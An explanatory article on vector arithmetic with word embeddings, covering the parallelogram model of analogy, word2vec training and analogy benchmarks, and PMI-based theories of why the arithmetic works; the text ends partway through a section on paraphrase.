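# Vector arithmetic from word2vec to latent-space and activation steering

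## Vectors, offsets and the parallelogram before 2013

Vector arithmetic, in machine learning, means adding and subtracting the lists of numbers, called vectors, that a model uses to represent words, images or passages of text, and then interpreting the result. In the best-known example, from 2013, researchers took the vector for "king", subtracted the vector for "man", added the vector for "woman" and found that the nearest word, apart from those three, was "queen". Others later applied the same arithmetic to the vectors from which image generators produce pictures, and later still to the vectors inside a language model while it runs, which is called steering. The arithmetic is simple, but it is harder to understand where the numbers come from and how to tell what the result means.

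### Points, shifts and angles

A vector is a list of numbers. Two numbers fix a point on graph paper, three fix a point in a room, and 300 fix a point in a space nobody can picture, though the same rules hold there. Adding two vectors means adding their matching entries, so (1, 4) + (2, 0) = (3, 4). The added vector can be seen as a shift, since adding (2, 0) moves any point two steps to the right. Subtracting one point from another gives the shift between them, called the offset.

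Suppose the first number records gender, with −1 for male and 1 for female, and the second records royalty on a scale from 1 to 4. Then man is (−1, 1), woman is (1, 1), king is (−1, 4) and queen is (1, 4). The offset from man to woman is (1, 1) − (−1, 1) = (2, 0), and the offset from king to queen is also (2, 0). Four points with matching offsets form a parallelogram (here it happens to be a rectangle), so any three of them give the fourth:

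king − man + woman = (−1, 4) − (−1, 1) + (1, 1) = (1, 4) = queen

In real data, the sum usually doesn't match any word exactly. Several words lie near it, and choosing one of them requires a measure of closeness.

One such measure starts from length, which comes from Pythagoras: the length of king is √((−1)² + 4²) = √17, or about 4.12. The dot product of two vectors multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results, so king · queen = (−1)(1) + (4)(4) = 15. It comes out high when both vectors have large entries in the same places, but it also grows with length, so long vectors have an advantage. Dividing by both lengths removes that advantage and leaves the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

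cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. It is 15/17, or 0.88, for king and queen, 0.86 for king and man, and 0.51 for king and woman. It does not depend on length, so (1, 1) and (4, 4) have a cosine of exactly 1 even though the two points are some distance apart.

### Describing a word by its neighbours

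In the 1950s the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues used people's responses to place words on three numerical scales: how pleasant the word is, how intense the emotion, and how much control it suggests. "Heartbreak" scored (2.5, 5.7, 3.6). Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, treat this as one root of the modern approach. The other root is the idea, from linguists of the same decade such as Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth, that words with similar neighbours have similar meanings. For example, a reader who doesn't know the word "ongchoi" but sees it next to garlic, rice and salty sauces will guess that it is a leafy green.

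A computer can make a crude version of that guess by counting. It goes through a large body of text, stops at each occurrence of a word and tallies the words within, say, four places on either side. Jurafsky and Martin give these counts from Wikipedia (the totals cover only the words shown):

| | computer | data | result | pie | sugar | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 2 | 8 | 9 | 442 | 25 | 486 |
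| strawberry | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60 | 19 | 80 |
| digital | 1,670 | 1,683 | 85 | 5 | 4 | 3,447 |
| information | 3,325 | 3,982 | 378 | 5 | 13 | 7,703 |
| total | 4,997 | 5,673 | 473 | 512 | 61 | 11,716 |

Each row is a vector. Computed from only the columns for pie, data and computer, the cosine between digital and information is 0.996, while between cherry and information it is 0.018. The program gets these values without being told which words relate to fruit or electronics.

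Raw counts have a weakness, though. Common words turn up next to everything, so a high count may say very little about the pair. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, corrects for this by comparing how often a word w and a neighbour c occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(w, c) = log[ P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c)) ]

Here P(w, c) is the share of all counted pairs that consist of w and c, and P(w) and P(c) are the shares that include w and c respectively. If the two words occurred independently, the numerator and denominator would be equal and the logarithm would be 0. Lee (2015), in *On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations*, writes the same quantity as log[P(c | w) / P(c)], where the ratio is how many times more likely the neighbour c becomes when w is nearby.

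Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, calculate PMI from the table above, treating it as the whole language. Cherry and pie occur together about 21 times as often as chance predicts, which gives a PMI of 4.38 with logarithms to base 2. Information and data occur together nine times as often as cherry and pie do, but their PMI is only 0.09, because both words are so common in the table that they would occur together nearly as often by chance. Cherry and computer have a PMI of −6.7. Very rare words tend to get very high values. Negative values are unreliable unless the body of text is enormous, so researchers often replace them with zero.

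### Word vectors, latent vectors and activations

Researchers have tried vector arithmetic on three kinds of vector: word vectors, which a program looks up in a table; latent vectors, which it feeds into a generator; and activations, which a model computes for each text.

**Word vectors.** A row of neighbour counts is as long as the vocabulary, often 10,000 to 50,000 entries, most of them zero. The word vectors of the past decade or so (also called word embeddings) are much shorter, typically 50 to 1,000 numbers, which a training procedure sets from text. The individual numbers have no clear meaning, so none of them stands for gender as one did in the toy example. Each word has the same vector in every sentence, so "bank" has one vector whether the subject is rivers or money. To get a word from a sum of word vectors, someone has to search the table for the row nearest to that sum.

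A latent vector is the list of numbers from which a generative model produces an image or other output. One such model, the variational autoencoder (VAE), has two networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an image and outputs a mean and a spread for each entry of the latent vector. The program draws a vector at random from the distributions these define, and the decoder turns it into an image. Training reduces the difference between the original image and the decoded one, and also pulls the encoder's distributions towards a standard bell curve. As a result, a vector drawn from that bell curve, without an input image, usually decodes into something plausible too.

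A generative adversarial network (GAN) achieves something similar without an encoder. Its generator turns a random vector into an image, and its discriminator estimates whether an image is real or generated. Training alternates between making the discriminator more accurate and adjusting the generator so that the discriminator makes more mistakes. The missing encoder matters for vector arithmetic because a VAE can produce a latent vector for any photograph, whereas users of a basic GAN start from random vectors and see which images come out. With either model, users interpret a sum of vectors by running the decoder or generator on it and looking at the image.

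**Activations.** An activation is the set of numbers that a network computes at a given layer for a given input. Most current language models are transformers, networks that cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector at each token position. That running vector is the residual stream. It begins as a row from a table, much as a word vector does. Each layer then computes an update, partly from the vectors at other positions, and adds it to what is already there:

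vector after the layer = vector before the layer + update

"Bank" starts with the same vector in "river bank" and "savings bank", but its vectors differ a few layers later. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. Anyone adding something to an activation has to do so while the model is running, and sees the effect in the text it then generates.

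### Rat is to pig as goat is to what?

The parallelogram came from psychology. In *A Model for Analogical Reasoning* (1973), Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed it as an account of how people solve analogies, and tested it by giving people analogies made of animal names.

They took their space from a 1969 study by Nancy Henley, who had asked people to rate the difference between every pair of 30 common mammals on a scale from 0 to 10. She then used a scaling program to look for an arrangement of 30 points whose distances fitted the ratings. Three dimensions gave a reasonable fit, and they could be labelled size, ferocity and humanness.

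In such a space, Rumelhart and Abrahamson argued, "A is to B as C is to D" means that the shift from A to B equals the shift from C to D, in direction and in distance. So the ideal answer to A : B :: C : ? lies at the point

I = C + B − A

There may be no animal at that point. The model predicts that the closer an available animal lies to I, the more often people will choose it.

A kinship example in the paper illustrates the rule without any measurements. Eight family terms sit at the corners of a cube, with coordinates of 0 or 1. Son is (0, 0, 0), daughter is (0, 0, 1) and uncle is (1, 1, 0). For son : daughter :: uncle : ?, the rule gives (1, 1, 0) + (0, 0, 1) − (0, 0, 0) = (1, 1, 1), the corner for aunt.

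In their first experiment, Rumelhart and Abrahamson made 30 analogy problems from randomly chosen animals. Each had four possible answers: one within 0.5 units of the ideal point, one between 0.5 and 1.0, one between 1.0 and 1.5, and one farther away. (One unit is roughly the distance from deer to elephant.) For example, the choices for rat : pig :: goat : ? were chimpanzee, cow, rabbit and sheep, and the listed solution ranks cow first and sheep second. Thirty-five students ranked the four answers to every problem. They ranked the animal closest to the ideal point first 70.9% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance, and the farthest first less than 5% of the time. The lower ranks also followed distance.

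To predict actual proportions the model needs a formula for how fast an answer's appeal falls with its distance d from the ideal point. Rumelhart and Abrahamson used exponential decay:

P(choose i) = exp(−αdᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−αdⱼ)

With α = 2.9, predicted and observed numbers of students correlated at 0.93. At that value, moving an answer half a unit farther away divides its odds against any other answer by about four. In the second experiment, which used the same animals in the same space, the best value of α was under 1.7, so the same move divides the odds by a little over two. The exponential shape fit fairly well in both experiments, but the rate does not seem to be a fixed property of the space.

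The second experiment was a stricter test of the geometry. If only the ideal point matters, two different analogies that lead to the same point should draw the same answers. One such pair was gorilla : deer :: bear : ? and beaver : sheep :: dog : ?. Forty-four people worked through problems from twelve pairs like this, and Rumelhart and Abrahamson compared the answers within each pair using a chi-squared statistic. It came to 109.7, when it would average about 60 if the model were exactly right. They noted that a few comparisons caused most of the excess, and that dropping the two worst reduced the statistic to 84.0, against an expected 54. They concluded that the model holds to a first approximation. That seems fair, but even the reduced figure would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times, so something about the particular analogy did affect people's answers.

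In the third experiment, perhaps the most persuasive, Rumelhart and Abrahamson picked three empty spots in the animal space, named them BOF, DAX and ZUK, and taught 25 people these invented animals only through analogies, such as sheep : cat :: BOF : bear. The learners then rated how different each invented animal was from the 30 real ones. Their ratings correlated with distance in the space at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, within the range of 0.86 to 0.98 for real animals in Henley's data. When asked to describe a BOF, whose spot lay between elephant and camel, people mostly described a large animal like a camel or giraffe. The results were weaker for the DAX, whose spot was near the chimpanzee. Several people described it as a rodent, and when Rumelhart and Abrahamson recomputed the space with the new ratings, the DAX moved about twice as far from its intended place as either of the others.

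None of these experiments compared the parallelogram with a simpler rule, such as picking the animal most like a goat. That comparison became central in later tests on people, as Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) recount in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*. Whether two shifts count as "the same" also depends on the measure. Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) point out in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* that the 1973 model compares offsets in both direction and length, while the cosine between two offsets compares only direction. The shifts (2, 0) and (6, 0) are identical by cosine but four units apart by distance.

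Rumelhart and Abrahamson did not claim that the rule covers analogy in general. They reported similar results with colours, but saw a problem when one term includes another, since the word "animal" has no obvious place in a space of mammals. They guessed that the method suits sets of things of one kind that differ by degrees on shared attributes, and were already turning to networks of linked concepts for the rest. The number of ratings needed was another obstacle, since thirty animals make 435 pairs to rate and a vocabulary of 50,000 words makes about 1.25 billion. Chen and colleagues write that, apart from a handful of applications, the model made little progress until researchers had word vectors that a computer could learn from text without human ratings.

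## Word2vec and the first analogy results, 2013–2014

Before the word2vec software existed, Tomas Mikolov, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig reported in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (2013) that adding and subtracting word vectors could solve analogies. The vectors came from a recurrent neural network language model that had not been trained on analogies. Such a model reads text one word at a time and predicts the next word. At each step it computes a hidden layer, a list of numbers that depends on the current word and the previous hidden layer. The current word enters through a table of input weights with one row per word. These rows are the word vectors, and training adjusts them only to improve the predictions. The offset from "apple" to "apples" was close to the offset from "car" to "cars", and king − man + woman was nearest to queen.

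To measure how often this worked, they compiled 8,000 questions about grammar. *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014) reused the questions a year later and gave examples such as good : best :: smart : smartest and work : worked :: accept : accepted. Vectors of 640 numbers from the recurrent network got 35% right, far above chance when the answer could be any word in a vocabulary of 82,000.

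### CBOW and skip-gram

That network took about eight weeks to train on one processor. Much of the computation was in the hidden layer, because each of its numbers depends on every number in the previous one. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Chen and colleagues (2013) proposed two models without a hidden layer, CBOW and skip-gram. They hoped that training these simpler models on far more text would make up for removing it. By the paper's formulas, a recurrent network of the size above uses about 420,000 parameters for each training word, while CBOW uses about 16,000 and skip-gram about 110,000.

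Both models keep two vectors for each word, an input vector v and an output vector v′. Users normally keep only the input vectors. Goldberg and Levy (2014), in *word2vec Explained*, offer a reason for having two. A word such as "dog" rarely occurs next to itself, so the model should give that pair a low score. With only one vector per word, the score would be the dot product of the vector with itself, which is its squared length and can't be negative.

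CBOW, short for "continuous bag of words", predicts a word from its neighbours. Take "the queen wore a crown", with "wore" as the word to predict:

1. Average the input vectors of the neighbours: h = (v_the + v_queen + v_a + v_crown) / 4.
2. Score every word j in the vocabulary with the dot product uⱼ = v′ⱼ · h.
3. Turn the scores into probabilities: pⱼ = exp(uⱼ) / Σₖ exp(uₖ). This formula is called the softmax.
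4. Compute the error eⱼ, which is pⱼ − 1 for "wore" and pⱼ for every other word.
5. Change each output vector to v′ⱼ − η eⱼ h, where η is a small step size, and subtract (η/4) Σⱼ eⱼ v′ⱼ from each of the four input vectors.

The error for "wore" is negative, so its output vector moves towards h. Every other output vector moves away from h, and the vectors of the words given the highest probabilities move furthest. The program then goes on to the next word. Because step 1 is an average, the order of the neighbours makes no difference.

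Skip-gram goes the other way and predicts each neighbour from the word in the middle. With "queen" in the middle, (queen, the), (queen, wore) and (queen, crown) each become a training example. For a text of T words, training looks for the vectors that maximise

(1/T) Σₜ Σⱼ log p(wₜ₊ⱼ | wₜ)

where j runs over the positions from c words before to c words after, leaving out 0. The probability is the softmax again, with the middle word's input vector in place of the average h. In practice the program picks a random distance between 1 and c for each middle word, so it uses close neighbours more often than distant ones.

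Rong (2014), in *word2vec Parameter Learning Explained*, compares training to strings between each word and its neighbours, which pull the vectors back and forth until they settle. "King" and "queen" can end up close together without ever occurring in the same sentence, because both occur near the same words, such as "throne" and "reign".

### Negative sampling

The softmax is slow to compute because its denominator sums over the whole vocabulary and has to be recomputed for every training example. In their first models, Mikolov and colleagues used a hierarchical softmax, which places the words at the ends of a binary tree's branches, so that a choice among a million words becomes about 20 choices between left and right. The follow-up paper, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever et al., 2013), introduced a simpler method called negative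 sampling.

Here the model no longer has to name the neighbour. It only has to tell real pairs of words from made-up ones. For a real pair such as (queen, crown), the program draws k words at random and pairs each with "queen". Training then maximises

log σ(v′_crown · v_queen) + Σᵢ log σ(−v′ᵢ · v_queen)

where i runs over the k random words, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The first term grows as the dot product of the real pair rises, and the other terms grow as the dot products of the made-up pairs fall. If the real pair has a dot product of 0, σ is 0.5, and the output vector of "crown" moves towards "queen" by 0.5η times the vector for "queen". Once the dot product has reached 4, σ is 0.98 and the same step shrinks to 0.02η. With k = 5, each example changes six output vectors instead of the whole table.

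Goldberg and Levy point out that without the made-up pairs, the model could get a perfect score by giving every word the same long vector, which would make every pair look real. Mikolov and colleagues got the best results by drawing the random words for these pairs in proportion to their frequency raised to the power ¾, so a word 10,000 times as common as another comes up only 1,000 times as often.

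Goldberg and Levy wrote "We don't really know" about why the method produces good word representations. They suggested that words with many neighbours in common should end up with similar vectors, but called this argument "very hand-wavy".

### The analogy test

Google's *word2vec* project opened on 30 July 2013 and offered free code for both models. The scoring program from Google (2013) turns the parallelogram into a procedure. Given a : a* :: b : ?, it does the following:

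1. Scale every word vector to length 1.
2. Compute s = b − a + a*.
3. Take the dot product of s with the vector of every word in the table except a, a* and b.
4. Return the word with the highest result, and count it as correct only if it is exactly the expected word.

All the word vectors have length 1, so ranking words by dot product is the same as ranking them by cosine. Step 3 includes the exclusion because s already contains b and a*, so one of them may well be the nearest word. How often this happens greatly affects what the test measures. The program also skips any question containing a word missing from the table.

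Mikolov and colleagues wrote 19,544 questions for this test, 8,869 of them semantic and 10,675 syntactic. They listed word pairs by hand in five semantic and nine syntactic categories, then combined two pairs from the same category to make each question. For example, 68 American cities and their states gave about 2,500 questions. They included only single words, so New York is missing, and they counted synonyms as mistakes.

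The semantic half of the test is mostly about geography. According to Church's *Word2Vec* (2016), 7,497 of the 8,869 semantic questions ask about capitals or about cities and their states, and another 866 ask about currencies. Only 506 concern family terms such as brother and sister, the category closest to king and queen.

Mikolov and colleagues compared four models that had learned vectors of 640 numbers from the same 320 million words. The last column gives scores on the earlier grammar questions. The feedforward network is an older design that predicts each word from a fixed number of preceding words, eight in this case.

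| | semantic | syntactic | earlier grammar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| recurrent network | 9% | 36% | 35% |
| feedforward network | 23% | 53% | 47% |
| CBOW | 24% | 64% | 61% |
| skip-gram | 55% | 59% | 56% |

The largest skip-gram model, trained on 6 billion words of news with vectors of 1,000 numbers, scored 65.6% on the whole test. A CBOW model of the same size scored 63.7%, so CBOW's weakness on the semantic questions mostly disappeared with more data and longer vectors. Increasing only the data or only the vector length helped less. In a smaller version of the test, doubling the text from 391 to 783 million words raised CBOW's score by less than a point with vectors of 50 numbers, but by almost four points with vectors of 600.

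The training method also affected the score. Mikolov and colleagues trained 300-dimensional vectors on a billion words of news. Skip-gram scored 59% with five negative samples and 47% with hierarchical softmax, and training took about the same time. They also tried discarding most occurrences of very common words before training, so that a word making up a thousandth of the text would lose about 90% of its occurrences. This cut the training time for negative sampling from 38 minutes to 14 and raised the score by one percentage point.

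Other researchers also found CBOW weaker than skip-gram, but the reason may have been a mistake in the code. İrsoy, Benton and Stratos (2020) found in *Corrected CBOW Performs as well as Skip-gram* that the released software did not divide by the number of neighbours (the 4 in step 5 above) when updating the input vectors. Correcting this raised CBOW's score on a mixed set of analogies from 76.8% to 82.1%, compared with 80.2% for skip-gram. But the mistake was in the code for negative sampling, and the models in the table used the hierarchical softmax, so it may not explain CBOW's 24%.

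### Right answers, odd answers and sums

Mikolov and colleagues published a table of examples from a skip-gram model with vectors of 300 numbers, and noted that only about 60% of them would count as correct. Given France and Paris, the model matched Italy with Rome. Given Einstein and scientist, it matched Picasso with painter and Messi with midfielder. Its wrong answers were often closely related to the right ones. Given copper and Cu, it produced Zn for zinc and Au for gold, but plutonium for uranium. Given Microsoft and its chief executive Ballmer, it answered Jobs for Apple, but Yahoo for Google and, for IBM, McNealy, who had run a different computer company. Given big and bigger, it answered "larger" for small. Given Japan and sushi, it answered pizza for the USA, which is hard to judge as right or wrong.

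One cause of such mistakes is that a single pair is a poor example of a relation. The offset from copper to Cu includes the step from metal to symbol, but also any other differences between the two words. When Mikolov and colleagues averaged the offsets of ten pairs and added the result, accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points. Averaging the offsets gives the same vector as subtracting the mean of the first words from the mean of the second words, so this was already a difference of means.

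Google later published vectors of 300 numbers for 3 million words and phrases, trained on about 100 billion words of news. With these, Church found that the word nearest to king − man + woman was queen, with a cosine of 0.71, followed by monarch at 0.62 and princess at 0.59. Crown prince, prince, kings and sultan were also in the top ten. Accuracy on analogies varied by category, from 91% for comparatives such as young : younger to 35% for currencies and 29% for turning adjectives into adverbs.

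Church also tried 190 analogies from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, such as audacious : boldness :: sanctimonious : hypocrisy. The program got only 1% right. His version was harder than the exam because the program had to find the last word in its whole vocabulary, while students choose among five pairs. Still, the same procedure gets most of the 2013 questions right. Part of the difference may come from how Mikolov and colleagues built their test. They reused a short list of pairs, so the 19,544 questions contain only 905 different words. Church got 98.7% right when he limited the search to words that could follow from those pairs.

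Plain addition worked too. Mikolov and colleagues treated common phrases as single words and found that Russia + river was close to Volga River, and that the nearest word to Czech + currency was koruna. Their explanation comes from the softmax, in which the probability of a neighbour c near a word x is proportional to exp(v′_c · v_x). Adding a second word's vector multiplies these terms:

exp(v′_c · (v_x + v_y)) = exp(v′_c · v_x) × exp(v′_c · v_y)

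A neighbouring word scores highly for the sum only if it is reasonably likely to appear near both words. "Volga River" often occurs in sentences with "Russian" and "river", so its vector should be similar to their sum. By the same rule, subtracting a word's vector divides by the probabilities of its neighbours. The argument relies on skip-gram's simplicity, and Mikolov and colleagues admitted that this can't be the full explanation, because vectors from recurrent networks, which are highly nonlinear, also answer more analogies as the training data grows.

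### Three similarities instead of one sum

The following year, Levy and Goldberg showed that the test could do without the parallelogram altogether. Let x be a candidate answer and let every word vector have length 1, so that a dot product of two words is also their cosine. Then

cos(x, b − a + a*) = (x · b − x · a + x · a*) / |b − a + a*|

The length in the denominator is the same for every candidate, so it has no effect on which one wins. The test therefore picks the x that maximises

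cos(x, b) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, a*)

In words, the winner is similar to b, similar to a* and not similar to a. Church's figures for man : woman :: king : ? show how the three parts add up:

| x | cos with king | cos with man | cos with woman | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| queen | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| monarch | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| princess | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| kings | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.59 |

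The totals are higher than the cosines Church reports because they are not divided by the length of the sum. "Kings" is more similar to "king" than "queen" is, but it has a lower total because it has so little similarity to "woman". Most of the total for "queen" comes from its similarity to "king".

A sum like this has a weakness, which Levy and Goldberg illustrated with London : England :: Baghdad : ?. The right answer, Iraq, should resemble England because both are countries, and resemble Baghdad because of where it is. They used long vectors of neighbour counts and got these cosines:

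| x | cos with Baghdad | cos with London | cos with England | sum rule | product rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosul | 0.244 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.244 | 0.236 |
| Iraq | 0.206 | 0.038 | 0.049 | 0.217 | 0.259 |

The sum picks Mosul, an Iraqi city. Iraq does better on the similarity to England, but those numbers are so small that the similarity to Baghdad decides the result. So Levy and Goldberg replaced the sum with a product, a rule they called 3CosMul:

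cos(x, b) × cos(x, a*) / (cos(x, a) + 0.001)

The 0.001 only prevents division by zero. Mosul scores 0.244 × 0.031 / 0.032 = 0.236 and Iraq scores 0.206 × 0.049 / 0.039 = 0.259, so Iraq scores higher. Because the rule multiplies and divides similarities, the ratios between them determine the ranking. Iraq's similarity to England is 58% higher than Mosul's, which outweighs Mosul's 18% higher similarity to Baghdad and its lower similarity to London. The rule requires nonnegative cosines, so for word2vec vectors Levy and Goldberg first converted each cosine to (cosine + 1)/2.

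They also tested a rule that compares only the directions of the two offsets and ignores how far apart the words are. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig had used it in 2013 for a task that supplies a list of word pairs to rank. The rule beat the sum on that task, 45% to 38%, but got 15% on the Google questions, compared with 63% for the sum. The Google questions require a search of the whole vocabulary, and a search in the direction from man to woman can find female words that have nothing to do with kings.

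### The same analogies from neighbour counts

Levy and Goldberg wanted to know whether the analogies depended on neural networks. They built two sets of vectors for the same 189,533 words from 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia. For the first set, they ran skip-gram with 15 negative samples and vectors of 600 numbers. For the second, they counted neighbours up to two words away, with a separate column for each neighbouring word at each position, and converted the counts to PMI with negative values set to zero. These count vectors have about 758,000 entries each, but nearly all the entries are zero, and half the words have 415 or fewer nonzero entries.

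| Google questions | skip-gram | count vectors |
|---|---|---|
| sum rule | 62.70% | 45.05% |
| product rule | 66.72% | 68.24% |

With the product rule the count vectors came out slightly ahead on the Google questions. On the earlier grammar questions they were slightly behind, with 56.8% against 59.1%. Levy and Goldberg concluded that skip-gram doesn't discover new patterns but preserves ones that were already in the counts. (In a separate paper that year they gave a mathematical reason, by showing that skip-gram with negative sampling implicitly factorises a table of PMI values.)

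That conclusion seems right, since a table of counts has no training in which the patterns could arise, but it is incomplete. The top row of the results table shows that skip-gram was almost 18 points better under ordinary addition and subtraction. The counts contain the information, but extracting it takes a special rule, whereas skip-gram's shorter vectors are much better suited to plain arithmetic. Levy and Goldberg suggest that the count vectors suffer more under the sum because each aspect of a word's meaning depends on a different set of columns, and these sets vary in size and weight.

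The two sets of vectors also had different strengths. Under the product rule, the count vectors scored 93% on world capitals, compared with 78% for skip-gram, while skip-gram led by 76% to 60% on family terms and by 66% to 49% on past tenses. The large share of geography questions in the test therefore helped the count vectors. Both sets often produced the same wrong answer to many questions. Skip-gram returned "Fresno" for 82 questions about cities and states, and the count vectors returned "who" for 138 questions about past tenses. Wrong answers that occurred at least ten times within one category made up 39% of skip-gram's errors and 49% of the count vectors' errors.

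Count vectors make the arithmetic easier to understand because each column corresponds to a known neighbouring word. To see what "woman" and "queen" share, Levy and Goldberg multiplied the two vectors entry by entry and looked at the largest results. These were for rare names of queens, such as Estrid and Adeliza, because PMI favours rare words. When they sorted the shared neighbours by frequency instead, the list began with "she", "her" and many women's names. For Berlin and Canberra, the shared neighbours included "embassy" and "consulate-general". In these vectors, a shift from king to queen would have to lower the entries for neighbours typical of men and raise those for neighbours such as "she", while leaving the royal ones roughly as they were. Levy and Goldberg offered this as an intuition. It suggests which entries should change, but doesn't explain why they should change by about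 the same amount from king to queen as from man to woman, which the parallelogram also requires.

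## Why the arithmetic works on word vectors

Explanations of the arithmetic start with the co-occurrence statistics that word2vec's vectors are learned from, because no step in the training makes the offset from king to queen match the offset from man to woman.

### Skip-gram and the table of PMI

Take one word w and one possible neighbour c. During negative sampling, the program sees them as a real pair in proportion to P(w, c), and as a made-up pair in proportion to k P(w) P(c), where k is the number of random words per example. The training objective is highest when the predicted probability equals the true share of real pairs:

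σ(v′_c · v_w) = P(w, c) / [P(w, c) + k P(w) P(c)]

Solving for the dot product gives

v′_c · v_w = log[ P(w, c) / (k P(w) P(c)) ] = PMI(w, c) − log k

Levy and Goldberg published this result in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014). Factorising a table means finding a vector for each row and each column so that their dot products reproduce the entries. Skip-gram with negative sampling therefore factorises a table of PMI values, each shifted down by log k. With five negative samples the shift is 1.61, which is large compared with many PMI values. But an analogy adds two word vectors and subtracts two, so the shift cancels, as Allen and Hospedales (2019) note in *Analogies Explained*. Drawing the random words in proportion to their frequency raised to the power ¾ adds another shift, which depends only on the neighbour c and cancels in the same way.

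The derivation assumes that every dot product can take its best value, which in general requires about as many numbers per vector as there are words in the vocabulary. With 300 numbers per word, the program can only approximate the table of PMI values. Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, checked how close the approximation is on text8, a sample of 100 million characters from Wikipedia. They chose training settings to match the theory as closely as possible, then compared each word's vector with one calculated directly from its row of PMI values. The average correlation was 0.64 for the 10,000 most common words, and "king" had one of the highest, at 0.83.

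So word vectors are roughly compressed rows of the PMI matrix, but that doesn't explain why those rows should form parallelograms.

### Ratios of probabilities in GloVe

Jeffrey Pennington, Richard Socher and Christopher Manning proposed an answer in 2014 along with GloVe ("Global Vectors"), a method that fits word vectors to a table of counts. If X is the number of times w and c occur together, GloVe minimises the following sum over all pairs, in the form that Lee gives:

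Σ f(X) (v_w · ṽ_c + b_w + b̃_c − log X)²

Each word again has two vectors, v and ṽ. The numbers b_w and b̃_c adjust for how common the words are. The weight f(X) is (X/100)^0.75, capped at 1, so a pair that occurs once has a weight of about 0.03 and any pair that occurs at least 100 times has a weight of 1. This limits the influence of rare pairs, whose counts are unreliable, without letting very common pairs dominate.

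The argument for analogies concerns how much more likely a neighbour χ is near one word than near another:

P(χ | king) / P(χ | queen) ≈ P(χ | man) / P(χ | woman)

For a neighbour such as "sleep" or "the", both ratios are close to 1. For "he" or "Henry" both are above 1, and for "she" or "dress" both are below 1. Lee shows how this leads to vector arithmetic. PMI(w, χ) is log[P(χ | w)/P(χ)], so taking the logarithm of both sides, with P(χ) cancelling out, gives

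PMI(king, χ) − PMI(queen, χ) ≈ PMI(man, χ) − PMI(woman, χ)

If this holds for every χ, the four rows of PMI form a parallelogram. Finding the word whose log ratios fit best is then the same calculation as finding the row nearest to king − man + woman.

This explains the arithmetic for long rows of PMI, but not for short vectors. To cover short vectors, Pennington and his colleagues proposed that differences between vectors should correspond to ratios of probabilities, and derived GloVe's formula from that. Arora, Li and colleagues (2015) objected in *RAND-WALK* that this assumes the linear structure it is supposed to explain. They also found an average error of 17% when they fitted short vectors to PMI. Comparing a candidate answer with the sum involves six dot products, and the resulting error is usually larger than the gap between the best answer and the runner-up, so the arithmetic should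 fail much more often than it does.

### A random walk through topics

Arora and colleagues set out to derive the PMI relation for short vectors from a model of how text arises. In the model a hidden vector c, of length 1, stands for the current topic. It moves a little in a random direction at each step, and at each step the model also produces a word w with probability

P(w | c) = exp(c · v_w) / Z_c

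where Z_c is the sum of exp(c · v) over the whole vocabulary. They assumed that the topic changes slowly, and that word vectors spread out evenly in all directions. The even spread makes Z_c almost the same number, Z, for nearly every topic. The derivation then takes four steps:

1. Two adjacent words w and w′ come from nearly the same topic, so their joint probability given c is about exp(c · (v_w + v_w′)) / Z².
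2. Average this over all topics. For a random c in d dimensions, the dot product of c with a fixed vector u roughly follows a bell curve with variance |u|²/d, and the average of its exponential is exp(|u|²/2d). So log P(w, w′) ≈ |v_w + v_w′|²/2d − 2 log Z.
3. In the same way, log P(w) ≈ |v_w|²/2d − log Z.
4. Subtract the logarithms of P(w) and P(w′) from that of P(w, w′). The squared lengths and log Z cancel, leaving PMI(w, w′) ≈ v_w · v_w′ / d.

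Step 3 also predicts that common words have longer vectors. Arora and colleagues trained vectors for 68,430 words on 3 billion words of Wikipedia and found a correlation of 0.75 between squared length and the logarithm of frequency. They also calculated Z_c for 1,000 random directions, and most values were within 10% of the average.

To get from PMI to analogies, they still assumed the ratio rule, with some noise added. Their contribution was to explain why the noise does so little damage. By the ratio rule, every word χ in the vocabulary gives one equation for the offset between man and woman:

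v_χ · (v_man − v_woman) = d log[ P(χ | man) / P(χ | woman) ] + error

With 68,430 equations for a few hundred unknowns, the errors largely cancel, as they do when someone averages repeated measurements. Arora and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the relative error shrinks by a factor of about √(d/n), where d is the number of dimensions and n is the vocabulary size. For 300 dimensions, this makes the error about 15 times smaller. This could explain why plain addition and subtraction worked so much better on skip-gram's short vectors than on Levy and Goldberg's long count vectors.

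The weak point is the assumption that word vectors spread evenly in all directions. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) point out that this would make all the important directions in the PMI table equally strong, while in Wikipedia their strengths vary widely. Arora and colleagues had partly anticipated this by showing that the noise argument needs only a roughly even spread. In their own vectors, the spread in the narrowest direction was about a third of the typical spread. Allen and Hospedales object to a different simplification, using the same vector for a word as both centre and neighbour, because it imposes mathematical conditions on the PMI table that ordinary text doesn't meet.

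### Sums, sides and paraphrases

Alex Gittens, Dimitris Achlioptas and Michael Mahoney asked in 2017 when the sum of several word vectors should match the vector of a single word. Their answer relies on paraphrase, where "king" paraphrases the set {man, royal} if each context word is as likely to appear near "king" as near "man" and "royal" occurring together.

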